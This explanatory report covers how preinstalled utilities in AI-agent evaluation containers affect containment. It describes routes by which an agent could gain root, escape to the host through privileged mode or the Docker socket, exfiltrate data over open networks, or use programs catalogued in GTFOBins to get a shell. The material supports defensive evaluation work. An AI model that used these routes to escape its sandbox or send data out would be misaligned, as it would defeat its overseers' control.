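# How preinstalled utilities affect the containment of AI agents in evaluations

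## Agent evaluation containers and the programs inside them

An AI agent is a language model that acts by repeatedly calling tools, such as one that runs shell commands. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators test agents on computer tasks such as repairing a code base, training a small model, or finding a secret that the testers hid on a vulnerable machine. They usually give the agent a container, which is a group of processes with a restricted view of the host machine they run on. The container typically comes with a shell, a scripting language, a package manager and a few network clients. The agent uses these preinstalled utilities for most of its legitimate work. In some configurations, it can also use them to gain permissions it wasn't granted, reach the host machine, or send data out.

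How much a given utility matters depends on what surrounds it, so it helps to know the path that a single command takes.

### One command, there and back

Inspect is an open-source framework for evaluating language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, develops it with Meridian Labs. It has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the *Inspect* guide. One of the guide's worked examples is a capture-the-flag task, in which the agent gets a Linux environment and has to find a hidden string. Evaluators call this kind of software a harness. It sends the model the task, passes the model's commands to the container and returns the output.

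The model only produces text. It responds to the task by requesting a call to the shell tool with a command, such as one that lists a directory. Inspect reads the request and runs the tool's code in its own process, outside the container. That code uses Docker, the software that manages the container, to run the command inside it. The listing program starts as a process in the container, prints the file names and exits. Inspect adds this output to the model's conversation, keeping at most 10 megabytes by default and dropping the beginning of anything longer. Errors the framework expects, such as a timeout or a refused permission, also go back to the model, which can try another way. An unexpected error, such as a lost connection to a remote container, ends that run. Otherwise the loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on messages, tokens, time or cost.

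Evaluators run agents' commands in containers because the commands come from the system under test. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute points out that nobody can reliably predict which tools a model will need, how proficient it will be, or whether it will pursue its own goals. When the institute released the toolkit, it worried mainly about accidental damage to infrastructure, though it was also running evaluations that deliberately test whether an agent can escape. Its protocol grades isolation along three axes: which tools the model gets, how well the host machine is protected, and what the agent can reach over the network. Disagreements about utilities follow similar lines. Some people would remove programs from the container, some would strengthen its isolation from the host, and some would focus on the network and the services that containers share.

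A tool's own code runs outside the container, and only the work it explicitly requests runs inside, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide. A custom tool that fetches a web page therefore uses the harness's network connection, as does Inspect's built-in web search, even if the container has no network. The institute expects that a future agent may try to target the harness from inside the container with injection attacks on Inspect's Python code, and is considering defences.

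METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, makes the same distinction in its harness, Hawk. METR's *Sandbox network isolation* guide classes the container as untrusted. The agent reaches the model only through the trusted program that runs the evaluation, so the container holds no model provider key for the agent to steal.

### The image and what comes with it

The machine on which a container runs, physical or virtual, is its host. Linux gives the container its restricted view through kernel features: namespaces hide other processes and give the container its own network stack, and control groups cap its share of memory and processor time. The container has no kernel of its own. It shares the host's, and that shared kernel is what separates one container from the next. A virtual machine has a stronger boundary, which, as Docker's *What is a container* explains, the hypervisor creates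 in hardware. (A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine for a single workload.)

The files come from an image, a packaged file system with its installed programs. By default, Inspect uses `python:3.12-bookworm`, the official Python image built on the Debian release codenamed "bookworm", but an evaluator can supply a build file that describes a different image.

Docker chooses the contents of its official images to suit a broad range of software developers. Its *Trusted content* page describes the default variants as often tuned for ease of use, with developer and build tools included. In Docker's example comparison, the ordinary Python 3.13 image held 610 packages in 412 megabytes, while a hardened version held 80 packages in 35 megabytes. Inspect's default image uses Python 3.12, so its package count may differ.

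Docker's *Base image hardening* and *Minimal or distroless images* are the most useful sources for a breakdown of programs by family. They describe what Docker's hardened images leave out, which ordinary images generally include.

| Family | Examples | Docker's reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Shells | sh, bash | An attacker can run arbitrary commands through one |
| Operating-system tools | ls, ps, cat | The application runs without them |
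| Package managers | apt | They let software into the container after the build |
| Compilers and interpreters | build tools, scripting languages | An attacker could run or inject malicious code with them |
| Debugging and download tools | curl, wget | They raise the risk of exploitation or leaked information |
| Unused libraries and language files | locales | They add bulk and more code to attack |

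The fourth row has an exception, because a Python image has to contain Python. Docker tells readers to run a short Python script in the hardened version to confirm that it works. The hardened image therefore keeps the most versatile of these programs, one that can read files, start processes and open network connections.

An inventory of an image's programs also goes out of date quickly. The name `python:3.12-bookworm` can point to a different image after the publisher's next update. For evaluators who want to control when the image changes, the UK AI Security Institute advises pinning its digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents, and updating the digest by hand.

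### Programs the harness needs

The evaluation harness also uses these utilities. To read a file from a Docker container, for instance to collect the agent's answer, Inspect needs a shell, the archiver `tar`, and `timeout`, which stops commands that run too long. Inspect's example configurations keep the container running with `tail`, a program that displays the end of a file but waits forever when set to follow an empty device. Each task's optional setup script is a bash script. An evaluator who strips the image down to one application therefore breaks parts of the harness.

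The harness can also add programs. For some tools, Inspect copies its own binaries into the running container, so a list of the image's packages would not include them. One of these is a small server that executes commands for Inspect. If an evaluator wants commands run as a chosen user, the server must run as root, the administrator account.

### Network defaults

When Inspect generates the container's configuration, it turns networking off, so a download client in that container can't connect to anything. But evaluators often write their own configuration, to raise a memory limit or add a second machine for the agent to attack. Their file replaces Inspect's rather than extending it, so the no-network setting is lost. Docker Compose then uses its default, a network with outbound internet access. The UK AI Security Institute tells evaluators to repeat the no-network line in their own file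 unless the task needs a connection, and to use an internal network where containers only need to communicate with each other.

That is easy to overlook because the memory limit works and the task runs. By contrast, METR's Hawk blocks outbound traffic from the container by default.

Some tasks need resources from outside the container, most often software packages. A common solution is a package mirror, an internal server that supplies packages so that containers don't have to contact the public registries. If the mirror fetches packages on demand, it has internet access that the container lacks, and the container can send it requests.

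### Root, capabilities and setuid programs

On traditional Unix systems, processes running as root (user ID 0) bypassed all of the kernel's permission checks, while all other processes were fully subject to them. Since version 2.2, Linux has split root's authority into separate powers called capabilities, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. One permits loading kernel modules, another changing network settings, and another ignoring the permissions on files. Some capabilities cover more operations than others. According to the manual's warning to kernel developers, one capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many that it can plausibly be called "the new root".

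Docker starts containers with a short list of allowed capabilities and drops the others, so root inside a container can do much less than root on the host. For example, Docker can prevent it from mounting file systems or loading kernel modules. According to Docker, the default capabilities and shared directories may still leave the isolation incomplete, either alone or together with a kernel vulnerability. Docker can also map the container's root to an ordinary user on the host, but this protection is off by default.

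A process can gain privileges by running certain programs. When anyone runs a program whose file is marked setuid, the process takes on the user ID of the file's owner, according to the Arch Linux manual page for program execution. If the owner is root, the process runs as root, which is how an ordinary user can change a password in a file that only root may write. Administrators can similarly attach capabilities to a program file. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes these two mechanisms as the most obvious cases in which a new program receives privileges that its parent did not have.

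### Three meanings of "breaking out"

People who report that an agent broke out of its container may mean any of three things, each involving different utilities.

An agent that starts as an ordinary user in the container may gain root privileges. It can then read anything the evaluator stored there under another account and alter the installed programs. The UK AI Security Institute tells evaluators not to rely on an ordinary user account to contain an adversarial model, because a capable one may get root. In many containers the agent has root from the start, since Docker runs commands as root unless the image or the evaluator names another user. In both cases the agent is still inside the container, and Docker considers it much harder for root in a container to seriously damage the host than for root on the host itself.

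An agent escapes a container when it reaches the host's own files or processes. The UK AI Security Institute found that the models it tested could frequently do this, when prompted to, in containers with common configuration mistakes. Its examples include running a container in privileged mode, which lifts most of the usual restrictions, and giving it access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker. The service behind that socket normally runs as root on the host and can share any host directory with a new container, so Docker advises that only trusted users control it. A simpler mistake is to give the container write access to a host directory. An agent could then change the configuration that later evaluations load, possibly without ever being root. Inspect refuses writable host directories unless the evaluator overrides the check, but the check doesn't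 cover privileged mode, host devices or the control socket.

Reaching outside systems and exfiltration, the sending of data out of the environment without permission, are both separate from escape. If the container has open egress, an ordinary user with a download client can send a file to a server on the internet without breaking any boundary between container and host. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a containment benchmark, scores escape and exfiltration separately, with eight challenges on escape and three on getting data past network filters. Four more require the agent to find planted credentials. A working password can also give an agent access to a system outside the container, and the agent may need only a text-search program to find one.

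### When a program adds power

An ordinary program runs with the authority of whoever starts it. If the agent's account may not read a file, then `cat` can't read it for the agent, and neither can Python or an archiver. If the container has no network, installing a better download client won't give the agent access to one. A program expands what the agent can do only if it carries extra privilege, as a setuid program does, or if it can reach something with more privilege or access, such as a root service in the same container, a package mirror with internet access, or Docker's control socket.

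Docker's command-line client is an example of the second case. It is useless in a container that cannot reach the Docker service. If the evaluator has exposed the Docker socket, the client is convenient but not necessary, because a Python script can make the same requests.

A compiler or a debugger may well make an agent faster at something it already had permission to do, without giving it any new permissions. No change to the image can put the host's kernel out of the agent's reach, because every program in an ordinary container makes requests to it. The kernel has full control of the machine, so a flaw in it can let an agent escape using a program with no special privileges.

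## What the catalogues of abused system programs record

Since 2018, security researchers have kept public lists of ordinary system programs that intruders misuse. Two of the main ones are GTFOBins, for Linux and other Unix systems, and LOLBAS, for Windows. Evaluators can use these lists to look for dangerous utilities in a container, but the contributors had human intruders in mind, who usually begin with much less access than an agent. Many entries explain how to obtain a shell, which evaluators normally give an agent at the start.

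### Why intruders use installed programs

Attackers "live off the land" when they use programs already on a system instead of bringing in malware. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) published guidance on the practice with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These agencies had observed Chinese and Russian state-sponsored groups living off the land to get into critical infrastructure organisations and stay there.

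Attackers who live off the land don't have to develop their own tools, and they are harder to detect. An installed program has the file hash and digital signature of legitimate software, so security products may treat it as safe. An intruder who runs it looks much like an administrator. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender, writing in The Hacker News (2025), quotes the leader of the BlackBasta ransomware group as saying, "If we use standard utilities, we won't be detected".

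The approach is decades old, especially on Unix, according to Broadcom's *Living off the land*. Broadcom also notes that an attacker must first get at least one command running on the target, for example through an attachment that a victim opens. An agent doesn't need this step, since the harness runs the commands it requests.

Using preinstalled utilities to blend in helps an agent less than it helps a human intruder, at least if somebody reads the transcript, because the harness records each command the agent requests, though not necessarily everything a script does once the agent has started it. It matters more to an agent that these utilities are already available. In a container without a network, the agent can't download a specialised tool, so it has to use what is there or write its own.

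### The two lists

The GTFOBins repository dates from 21 May 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The Windows list began as the personal repository of a GitHub user called api0cradle, then moved to a dedicated project, LOLBAS's *Living Off The Land Binaries And Scripts* (2018), whose first commit was on 9 June. Contributors were still adding programs in December 2025.

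To qualify for LOLBAS today, a file must be signed by Microsoft and either come with Windows or be downloadable from Microsoft. It must also have an "unexpected" function that would be useful to an advanced hacking group or a red team (testers who imitate attackers). An early version of the criteria also accepted software from any reputable vendor or open-source project. The functions it counted included running or compiling code, transferring files, collecting credentials, and bypassing the Windows prompt for administrator approval. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes notes on security threats, says the compilers in Microsoft's .NET Framework can compile code on the spot.

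GTFOBins lists Unix programs that can bypass local security restrictions "in misconfigured systems". Some of the functions it lists are as simple as reading a local file. Splunk's *Linux Living Off The Land* explains that these behaviours are typically built-in features, not vulnerabilities, and are not malicious by default. Security updates therefore won't usually remove them, and the fix is to change the configuration.

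Most evaluation containers run Linux, so GTFOBins is the more useful of the two for evaluators.

### What an entry contains

A GTFOBins entry lists the functions a program can serve and gives a code example for each context in which a function works. GTFOBins' *Scope* defines eleven functions. Four run commands: an interactive shell, single commands, a "reverse shell" that connects out to a waiting attacker, and a "bind shell" that waits for the attacker to connect. Another four are reading, writing, uploading and downloading files. A program may also load a shared library, and with it someone else's code, into its own process. It may raise privileges indirectly, for instance by changing the ownership of another program's file. It may also inherit the functions of a second program that it opens, such as a text viewer that shows its output.

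The contexts describe the privilege that the program must already have:

- **Unprivileged:** any user can perform the function.
- **Sudo:** the user starts the program through `sudo`, which runs a command as another user, usually root, if the administrator's rules allow it. The program then keeps root's privileges.
- **SUID:** the program's file has the setuid mark and the right owner, and the program doesn't give up the privileges it receives.
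- **Capabilities:** the program's file carries particular Linux capabilities.

The access a text editor gives a user depends on the privileges it runs with. Many editors can read and write files and start a shell. When an ordinary user opens the editor, the shell has only that user's privileges. But an administrator may add a `sudo` rule that lets the user run the editor as root to maintain one protected configuration file. Any shell the editor starts then also runs as root, so the user can do anything root can.

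Some setuid programs run commands by passing them to the system's default shell, and certain versions of that shell drop the extra privileges when they start. The same setuid program may therefore give an agent root access in one image but not in another. GTFOBins has a field that flags programs that use the default shell in this way.

None of the four contexts covers network access. An upload entry can describe how the receiving machine should accept the data, but its context covers only local privileges. An entry can therefore list a download client as usable by any unprivileged user even when the container has no network, so an evaluator has to check network access separately.

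### How often attackers use these programs

The first large measurement, *Survivalism* (2021), covered Windows malware. Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues gathered 31.8 million samples and obtained sandbox behavior reports for about 16 million of them. They counted a sample if it ran at least one system program from their list, which is a low bar. In malware from advanced hacking groups, many of them state-sponsored, the most common program was `ping`, which tests network connections. The malware often ran it just to delay itself.

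On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware samples used at least one of the programs, compared with 26.26% of samples from the advanced groups and 2.05% of harmless software. Most malware families rarely ran these programs, but a few did so in nearly every sample.

Barr-Smith and colleagues found that "unexpected" uses of system programs, the kind that LOLBAS collects, made up less than 2% of the usage they measured in malware. Malware mostly ran these programs for ordinary purposes, such as changing settings or stopping security software. The unexpected uses in a catalogue may therefore be a poor guide to what attackers do most often.

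The researchers also tested ten antivirus products by using six Windows programs in turn to open a remote-control connection. The products detected four of the 60 attempts. Nine months later, after the researchers had informed the vendors, the products detected 25. In 19 of those 25 cases, the researchers evaded detection again by changing the code they delivered while using the Windows program in exactly the same way. Some vendors said that detection rules for these cases were prone to false alarms.

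Zugec reports a far higher figure in The Hacker News. Bitdefender analysed 700,000 security incidents and found such programs in 84% of the high-severity attacks. The article promotes a Bitdefender product that restricts these programs, so the figure calls for some caution. The two studies also counted different things. Barr-Smith and colleagues counted malware files that run by themselves and excluded commands typed by people. Bitdefender examined the whole chain of commands in each incident, and Zugec writes that most modern attacks involve manual hacking. An agent that reads each result before choosing its next command resembles a human operator more than a malware file.

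Neither percentage estimates how often an agent would misuse a utility in a Linux container. Barr-Smith and colleagues left Linux to future work, and the programs Zugec discusses are all for Windows.

### The 2024 guidance

CISA and its partners recommend both detection and hardening, and warn that none of these measures is foolproof. For detection, they want organisations to keep detailed central logs that an intruder can't alter, and to establish which accounts normally run a given program, and with which arguments, so that automated tools can flag unusual activity. Default logging often records too little for this. The agencies' own red teams frequently live off the land, meaning they use programs already on the system, and defenders rarely notice.

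The agencies' hardening advice includes restricting which applications may run, dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and uninstalling software a machine doesn't need. They also suggest choosing a small set of administrative tools, logging their use closely, and blocking or raising an alert on all others.

Even so, the guide's appendix of abused programs advises against blocking or limiting them indiscriminately, because administrators need them. Bitdefender's data in The Hacker News supports this. Attackers often use PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, but it was also running on 73% of the machines in the data, often because other applications had started it. Both pieces of advice depend on what a machine is for. In an evaluation, it is for the agent's task, which may require many of the programs that an ordinary server could do without.

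The guide's Linux examples are more directly useful to evaluators. CISA describes attackers who transfer files with Python, reuse SSH credentials to log in to other machines, and exploit setuid programs or scheduled jobs that run with elevated permissions. It recommends checking the permissions on program files. The guide also covers the cloud instance metadata service, which can supply credentials to software on a virtual machine without a password. If an agent's container can reach this service, the agent may be able to fetch those credentials with almost any program that can make a web request.

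### Ordinary containers run the same programs

The advice to look for departures from normal activity works only if normal activity is stable enough to describe. It should be more stable in containers, since each one typically runs a single application. CrowdStrike, a security company, tested this with nine widely used applications, including the web server Nginx and the database MySQL, chosen because users don't customise them much. Its researchers searched billions of container events for 34 general-purpose Linux utilities that intruders often use, such as `curl`, `ssh`, `tar` and `apt`.

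At least one of these utilities had run in a container at nearly two-thirds of the companies. The researchers saw 29 of the 34 utilities across all Nginx containers, and at least 24 across the containers of every other application except the message broker RabbitMQ.

They also measured how similar the containers for each application were. For each pair, they divided the number of utilities that both containers had run by the number that either had run, a measure called Jaccard similarity. If one container runs `curl`, `tar` and `gzip`, and another runs `curl` and `ping`, they have one utility in common out of four, an overlap of 25%. The average overlap was 29% for ZooKeeper, which coordinates distributed systems, and 37% for the search engine Elasticsearch. MySQL had the highest, at 76%. Hundreds of companies had an average overlap below 50% even among their own containers for the same application.

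The list of utilities may exaggerate the differences between containers a little. It has five names for `netcat` and its variants, which open raw network connections, so two containers that use different versions for the same job would appear to have less in common than they do.

Most of the activity was harmless. Containers used `curl` for health checks and to export performance data, and their startup scripts fetched credentials and installed software. Backup jobs compressed data with `tar` or `gzip` and sent it elsewhere with `curl`, and an attacker might steal data the same way. CrowdStrike concluded that it is impossible to accurately profile a container from its utilities alone. The data supports this conclusion, though CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in it because the company sells a broader kind of detection.

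An agent is likely to be less predictable than a database. While repairing a code base, it might install packages, unpack archives and download documentation, and do these things differently on the next run. An alarm on every use of `curl` would mostly flag legitimate work. The destination of a connection, the file a program opens and the account it runs under are more informative.

### What still matters when the agent has a shell

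The table applies the catalogues to an agent with shell access as an ordinary user. It draws on the functions and contexts in GTFOBins, examples from CISA and LOLBAS, and how each family of programs normally works.

| Family | Function catalogued | Precondition | Does it still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shells (`sh`, `bash`) | Run commands | None for the user's own authority; a setuid mark or `sudo` rule for root's | Only if the shell gets extra privilege |
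| Interpreters (Python, Perl, Ruby) | Run code, read and write files, transfer data | Extra privilege for protected files; a network for transfers | Yes, if either is present |
| Compilers | Build new programs from source code | Permission to write and run files | Rarely, because the new program has only the agent's authority |
| Package managers (`apt`, `rpm`) | Install software and run its installation scripts | Root or a `sudo` rule for system packages; a registry or mirror for new ones | Yes, if the agent has such a rule or can reach a mirror |
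| Download and remote-login clients (`curl`, `wget`, `ssh`) | Transfer files, log in to other machines | A network route, and usually credentials for a login | Yes, if there is a route |
| Archivers and editors (`tar`, `vi`) | Read and write files, start commands | A setuid mark, `sudo` rule or capability to exceed the user's authority | Only with that extra privilege |
| Privilege-changing programs (`sudo`, `su`) | Run commands as root or another user | A rule that allows it, or a password | Yes, because they can make the agent root |

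Most unprivileged entries give this agent no new abilities. An editor that can start a shell, for example, only gives it a second shell with the same authority. The exceptions are functions that use the network, including the reverse shell, which the agent could use to let somebody outside run commands in the container without going through the harness.

An evaluator can therefore start from the image's configuration instead of working through the whole catalogue. The programs to look up are those that have the setuid bit or capabilities, that `sudo` rules allow the agent to run, or that scheduled jobs run as root. These are usually a small fraction of the programs in the image.

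If the agent already runs as root, the `sudo` and setuid entries generally don't matter, because they describe ways to gain privileges it already has. Any further access it can gain depends on the network and on what the evaluator has exposed from the host.

The shell entries matter again if the evaluator doesn't give the agent a shell. A harness can offer a model only a few approved programs, such as an editor, an archiver and a search tool. If one of them can start a shell, the agent can use it to run everything else in the container that its account permits. Human intruders who use GTFOBins are in a similar position, and LOLBAS exempts programs that bypass lists of approved applications from its "unexpected" rule. An evaluator who relies on a list of approved programs should check each one for the shell and command functions, including programs that seem only to display text.

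## The case for removing programs from the image

An evaluator who leaves a program out of the image doesn't have to work out how an agent might misuse it. The agent can't run a program that isn't there, and nobody has to patch it. If the program turns up later, the evaluator has a reason to investigate.

The argument is strongest for programs that carry extra privilege. If the container has no `sudo` or other setuid programs, the agent can't become root through a careless `sudo` rule or a flaw in a setuid program. An agent running as an ordinary user can't recreate these programs either, because only a process with root's authority can create a setuid program that belongs to root. The benefit of removing unprivileged programs is less certain, because the agent may be able to replace them, for example by writing its own archiver in Python.

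### The rules for ordinary containers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2017) released its guide to container security, SP 800-190, in September 2017. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) introduced the guide a month later in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*. They write that an image should include "only the executables and libraries required by the app itself".

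They also explain that operators usually leave a container unchanged after deploying it. To update it, they build and test a new image, destroy the old container and start a replacement. If everyone follows this practice, a program that wasn't in the image points to a mistake or an intruder. The evidence is weaker in reality because some startup scripts install software, as CrowdStrike's researchers found, and an agent may install packages as part of its task. A new program is still suspicious if the task gave the agent no reason to install it.

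The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes configuration standards, has a similar rule in its Docker Benchmark. The security company Tenable reproduces the wording from version 1.7.0 for users of its Nessus scanner: "You should not install anything within the container that is not required." This check is manual in Nessus. A scanner can list the packages in an image, but it can't easily determine which ones the application needs.

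CIS suggests starting from a small base image such as Alpine or BusyBox instead of the standard Debian or Red Hat images. A small image can still include many tools, though. BusyBox packs compact versions of many Unix utilities, including a shell, into one file.

Google's "distroless" images go further, containing only an application and what it needs to run, without a shell or package manager, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms. Chainguard's *Getting started with distroless container images* makes the same case for the company's own products, arguing that an image with fewer programs has fewer places for vulnerabilities.

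Docker's *Hardened Images Explained* says that administrators usually harden a virtual machine by locking down a full operating system, whereas they harden an image by starting with very little and adding what the application requires. The difference matters most for programs nobody thought about, which stay in the virtual machine but never get into the image.

Rules for the image cover only part of a container's security. Docker's *CIS Benchmark* page describes hardened images that meet all of the benchmark's image rules except one, which concerns a signing system that Docker has retired. The benchmark also has rules for the host, the Docker service and the way a container runs, which the operator is responsible for meeting. An evaluator could run a fully compliant image in privileged mode, or with access to Docker's control socket, and lose most of the protection.

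### Building an image without keeping the tools

Developers often need a compiler and a package manager to prepare software that can run without either. A multi-stage build lets them use these tools during the build and leave them out of the final image.

Suppose an evaluator wants a small web server, written in Go, for an agent to query. The first stage of the build starts from an image that contains the Go compiler, downloads the server's libraries and compiles the program. The second stage starts from a nearly empty image and adds only the compiled file. According to Docker's *Multi-stage builds* manual, the developer chooses which files to copy between stages, and everything else stays out of the final image. This also works for interpreted languages such as Python, but the final image then needs the interpreter.

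Deleting the compiler at the end of an ordinary build does not fully remove it from the image. An image consists of layers, and each build step adds a layer without changing the ones below. Processes in the container can no longer access the compiler, but its files remain in a lower layer and still take up space.

The choice of base image also makes a large difference. In *An Effective Docker Image Slimming Approach*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) put a 319-byte script on the standard image for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. That image took up 1.1 gigabytes and included Git and Python, neither of which the script used. They counted 1,678 commands in the standard image and 878 in the official slim version.

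### Trimming an image automatically

Even a slim image usually holds more than its application needs, and several tools are designed to find the excess automatically. A common method is to run the application on sample work, record which files it opens, and delete the others. This risks deleting files that the application needs only rarely and didn't open during the sample work.

Han and colleagues give the example of a server that runs `ls` when a client requests a directory's contents. If no client connects while the trimming tool is monitoring the server, the tool deletes `ls`. The server still starts, but it fails when a client makes that request.

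Researchers tested Slim, a popular tool for shrinking container images, on 20 JavaScript projects picked at random from 1,000 widely used packages. Each image ran the project's own tests at startup. Slim cut the size of the images built on standard Node.js by at least 89%, but only two of the 20 projects still ran correctly.

The researchers' own tool, δ-SCALPEL, works without running the application. It searches the source code of the project and its packages for system commands that the code might call, and keeps those commands. All 20 projects still worked afterwards. On average, the tool reduced the number of commands from 1,678 to 498 in the standard image and from 878 to 224 in the slim one. It can't do the same for an agent's own container, because the agent composes its commands during the run, so they aren't in the source code beforehand.

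*The Cure is in the Cause* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2023) also found that trimming tools often break images. The researchers took the 20 most downloaded application images from Docker Hub, a public registry, and wrote two to seven test workloads for each. Slim produced working versions of eight images, and another tool, Cimplifier, produced working versions of seven. Both tools start recording only after the container is running, so they miss files that the application reads during startup.

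The researchers then built a file system, BAFFS, that moves each file into a separate layer when the application opens it. After running the workloads, the researchers kept that layer and discarded the files that nothing had opened. All 20 trimmed images ran their workloads successfully, and more than half had shrunk by over 60%. The image for the web server Nginx went from 183 megabytes to 12.

To test the effect of sample work that is too narrow, they trimmed each image again using only its most basic workload, then ran all the workloads on the result. Eighteen of the 20 images passed. The trimming had removed a file from one of the other two and a directory from the other, so the publishing platform Ghost could no longer serve its site map and the Apache web server could no longer list a directory.

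That is a good result for ordinary applications, though each was tested on only a handful of workloads. But the researchers left out general-purpose operating-system images because these have no particular application to trim for. A coding agent's container is more like those images than like a web server's container.

### Fewer known vulnerabilities

Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) give some support to the claim that absent software needs no patching in *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*. They studied 15 containers that trained, tuned or served models with the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. They ran one task in each container, applied a modified version of Cimplifier to remove the files the task hadn't used, and searched for known vulnerabilities with two scanners.

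Thirteen of the 15 containers lost more than half their size. One that tuned the language model BERT shrank from 8.52 gigabytes to 1.74. The researchers compared three trimmed containers with the originals and found the same accuracy and almost identical running times. Between 66% and 99% of the known vulnerabilities were in files that the task didn't need. Machine-learning packages accounted for most of the excess size, but general-purpose packages, which include `curl`, accounted for most of the vulnerabilities.

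These percentages probably overstate the gain in containment, because a simple count of vulnerabilities doesn't distinguish flaws in setuid programs and root services from less serious flaws in ordinary programs.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that a different task may need different files. They consider this acceptable for machine learning in production, where a container either trains a model or serves it. But an agent that has to build a small model might train, tune and serve it in the same container.

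### NVIDIA's sandbox for agents

NVIDIA has applied the same reasoning to the image for NemoClaw, its software for running agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes in a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening*, the company removes the compilers `gcc` and `g++`, the build program `make`, and the network tool `netcat` because they "are not needed at runtime and would widen the attack surface". Developers who need a compiler can run it in an earlier build stage and copy only the results into the image.

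The image keeps a shell, the text editor `vi`, and two small programs for handling data and text files. Many versions of `vi` can start a shell, but the agent already has one.

NVIDIA gives no measurement of the removal's effect, and it combines the removal with several other restrictions, including one that uses Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that limits which files a process may read or change.

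| Restriction | Purpose | Limitation that NVIDIA describes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 512 processes | Stops a program that endlessly copies itself | Doesn't cover shells that a user opens with the sandbox's connect command |
| At most 65,536 open files | Stops a runaway process from using up the supply | The same |
| Fewer Linux capabilities | Reduces what a privileged process can do | The build file can't enforce this, so anyone who starts the image directly must configure it |
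| Read-only system directories | Stop the agent from replacing system programs or changing trusted certificates | On a kernel without Landlock, the rule silently has no effect and only ordinary file permissions remain |

The read-only directories reinforce the removal because the agent can't put a compiler back in its usual place. It can still create files in its home and temporary directories, since ordinary work would be difficult otherwise.

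NemoClaw also needs one program specifically for security. Its images include `setpriv`, which the startup process uses to switch from root to less privileged accounts. If `setpriv` is missing when that switch is needed, NemoClaw does not start, because it would otherwise have to run the agent's services as root. An evaluator who deleted every program related to privileges would therefore stop the sandbox from working.

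### What a coding agent needs

However, a coding agent needs many of the programs that these rules would remove. Under the rules, developers keep what the application requires, which for a database is a fairly definite list. A coding agent works through a shell, and to repair a Python project it also needs Python, usually Git, and whatever the project's tests call. The harness needs programs too, such as `tar` and `timeout` for Inspect. An evaluator can therefore remove some programs from such an image, but rarely nearly all of them.

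The evaluator may not know in advance everything the agent will need. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code over several turns, including benchmark tasks, data science and debugging. In 30.8% of the sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. In one, the agent classified the sentiment of product reviews, then used other packages to compare and plot the reviews, and another to sort them by topic. It chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, so its first code didn't show every package it would need.

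These figures cover software packages, not system utilities such as `tar`, and in about 70% of the sessions the first turn revealed all the packages. Even so, an evaluator has to choose the image before the first turn.

To make sandboxes start faster, Sivaraman and colleagues planned to save copies with packages already loaded. They also estimated that giving 90% of a sample of 9,325 scripts a copy with exactly the right packages would take 1,306 copies and 351 gigabytes. A single copy built around a few common data-science packages could serve 83% of the scripts, though some needed a few more packages from disk. For evaluators, this suggests that one image for each family of tasks is more practical than a minimal image for each task.

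People who favour removal can accept all of this, because removing only some programs can still make an image safer. Few coding tasks need `sudo` or the setuid program that changes passwords, so those are good candidates to remove first. Whether a compiler can be removed depends more on the task. Some Python packages compile C code during installation, so an agent can't install them without a compiler.

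Bare images are also more practical for the other containers in an evaluation, such as a database that the agent contacts only over the network. A deliberately vulnerable server is harder to strip, because the intended solution may require the agent to open a shell on it.

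## The case for stronger isolation around the container

An agent that has Python can write its own versions of many of the utilities an evaluator removes. Some people therefore argue that evaluators should concentrate on the boundary around the container. An agent with only an interpreter may still reach the host if that boundary fails, whereas a boundary that holds limits the damage to the agent's own environment, even if the agent has every program in Debian.

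Any program, whether preinstalled or written by the agent, needs a kernel to open a file, start a process or send data. On this view, whether an agent can escape depends mainly on which kernel handles those requests and what that kernel controls.

### Why a shared kernel is a weak boundary

When a Python script in an ordinary container opens a file, it makes a system call, which switches the processor from the script's code to the kernel's. The kernel looks up the file, checks the permissions and gives the script access. Kernel code runs with full control of the machine, and the same kernel serves the host and every other container.

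A flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls may let the script change the kernel's records, including which user the script runs as and which files it can see. The container's restrictions exist only in those records, so they offer no protection once the script can rewrite them.

Linux has a lot of code in which such a flaw could occur. File systems, device drivers and network functions all run inside one privileged program, a design known as a monolithic kernel. In a lecture on virtualization, the Barkhausen Institut, a German research institute, described monolithic designs as prone to privilege escalation and noted that ordinary processes can call any part of the kernel's interface. Docker blocks some of the rarer calls by default, but it has to allow most calls because ordinary software uses them.

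A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, usually exposes much less. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, says this is why people generally consider containers weaker isolation than virtual machines. Microsoft offers Windows containers with and without hypervisor isolation, and the container-security blogger raesene (2022) quotes its position that "only hypervisor-isolated containers provide a security boundary".

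Ordinary containers remain popular for good reasons. According to the Barkhausen Institut's lecture, isolation on a single kernel offers excellent performance, compatibility and ease of use.

### Why an ordinary user account is not enough

An easier measure is to run the agent as an ordinary user instead of root. According to the security company iVision, Docker's documentation calls this "the best way to prevent privilege-escalation attacks from within a container". But the UK AI Security Institute warns against relying on it to contain a model that actively works against its restrictions.

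Running the agent under an ordinary account removes powers it would otherwise have from the start. But this protects the evaluator only as long as the kernel, every setuid program and every root service in the container are free of exploitable flaws, and an agent with a shell can spend hours looking for such a flaw. An evaluator should therefore use an ordinary account and also choose a boundary that would hold if the agent became root.

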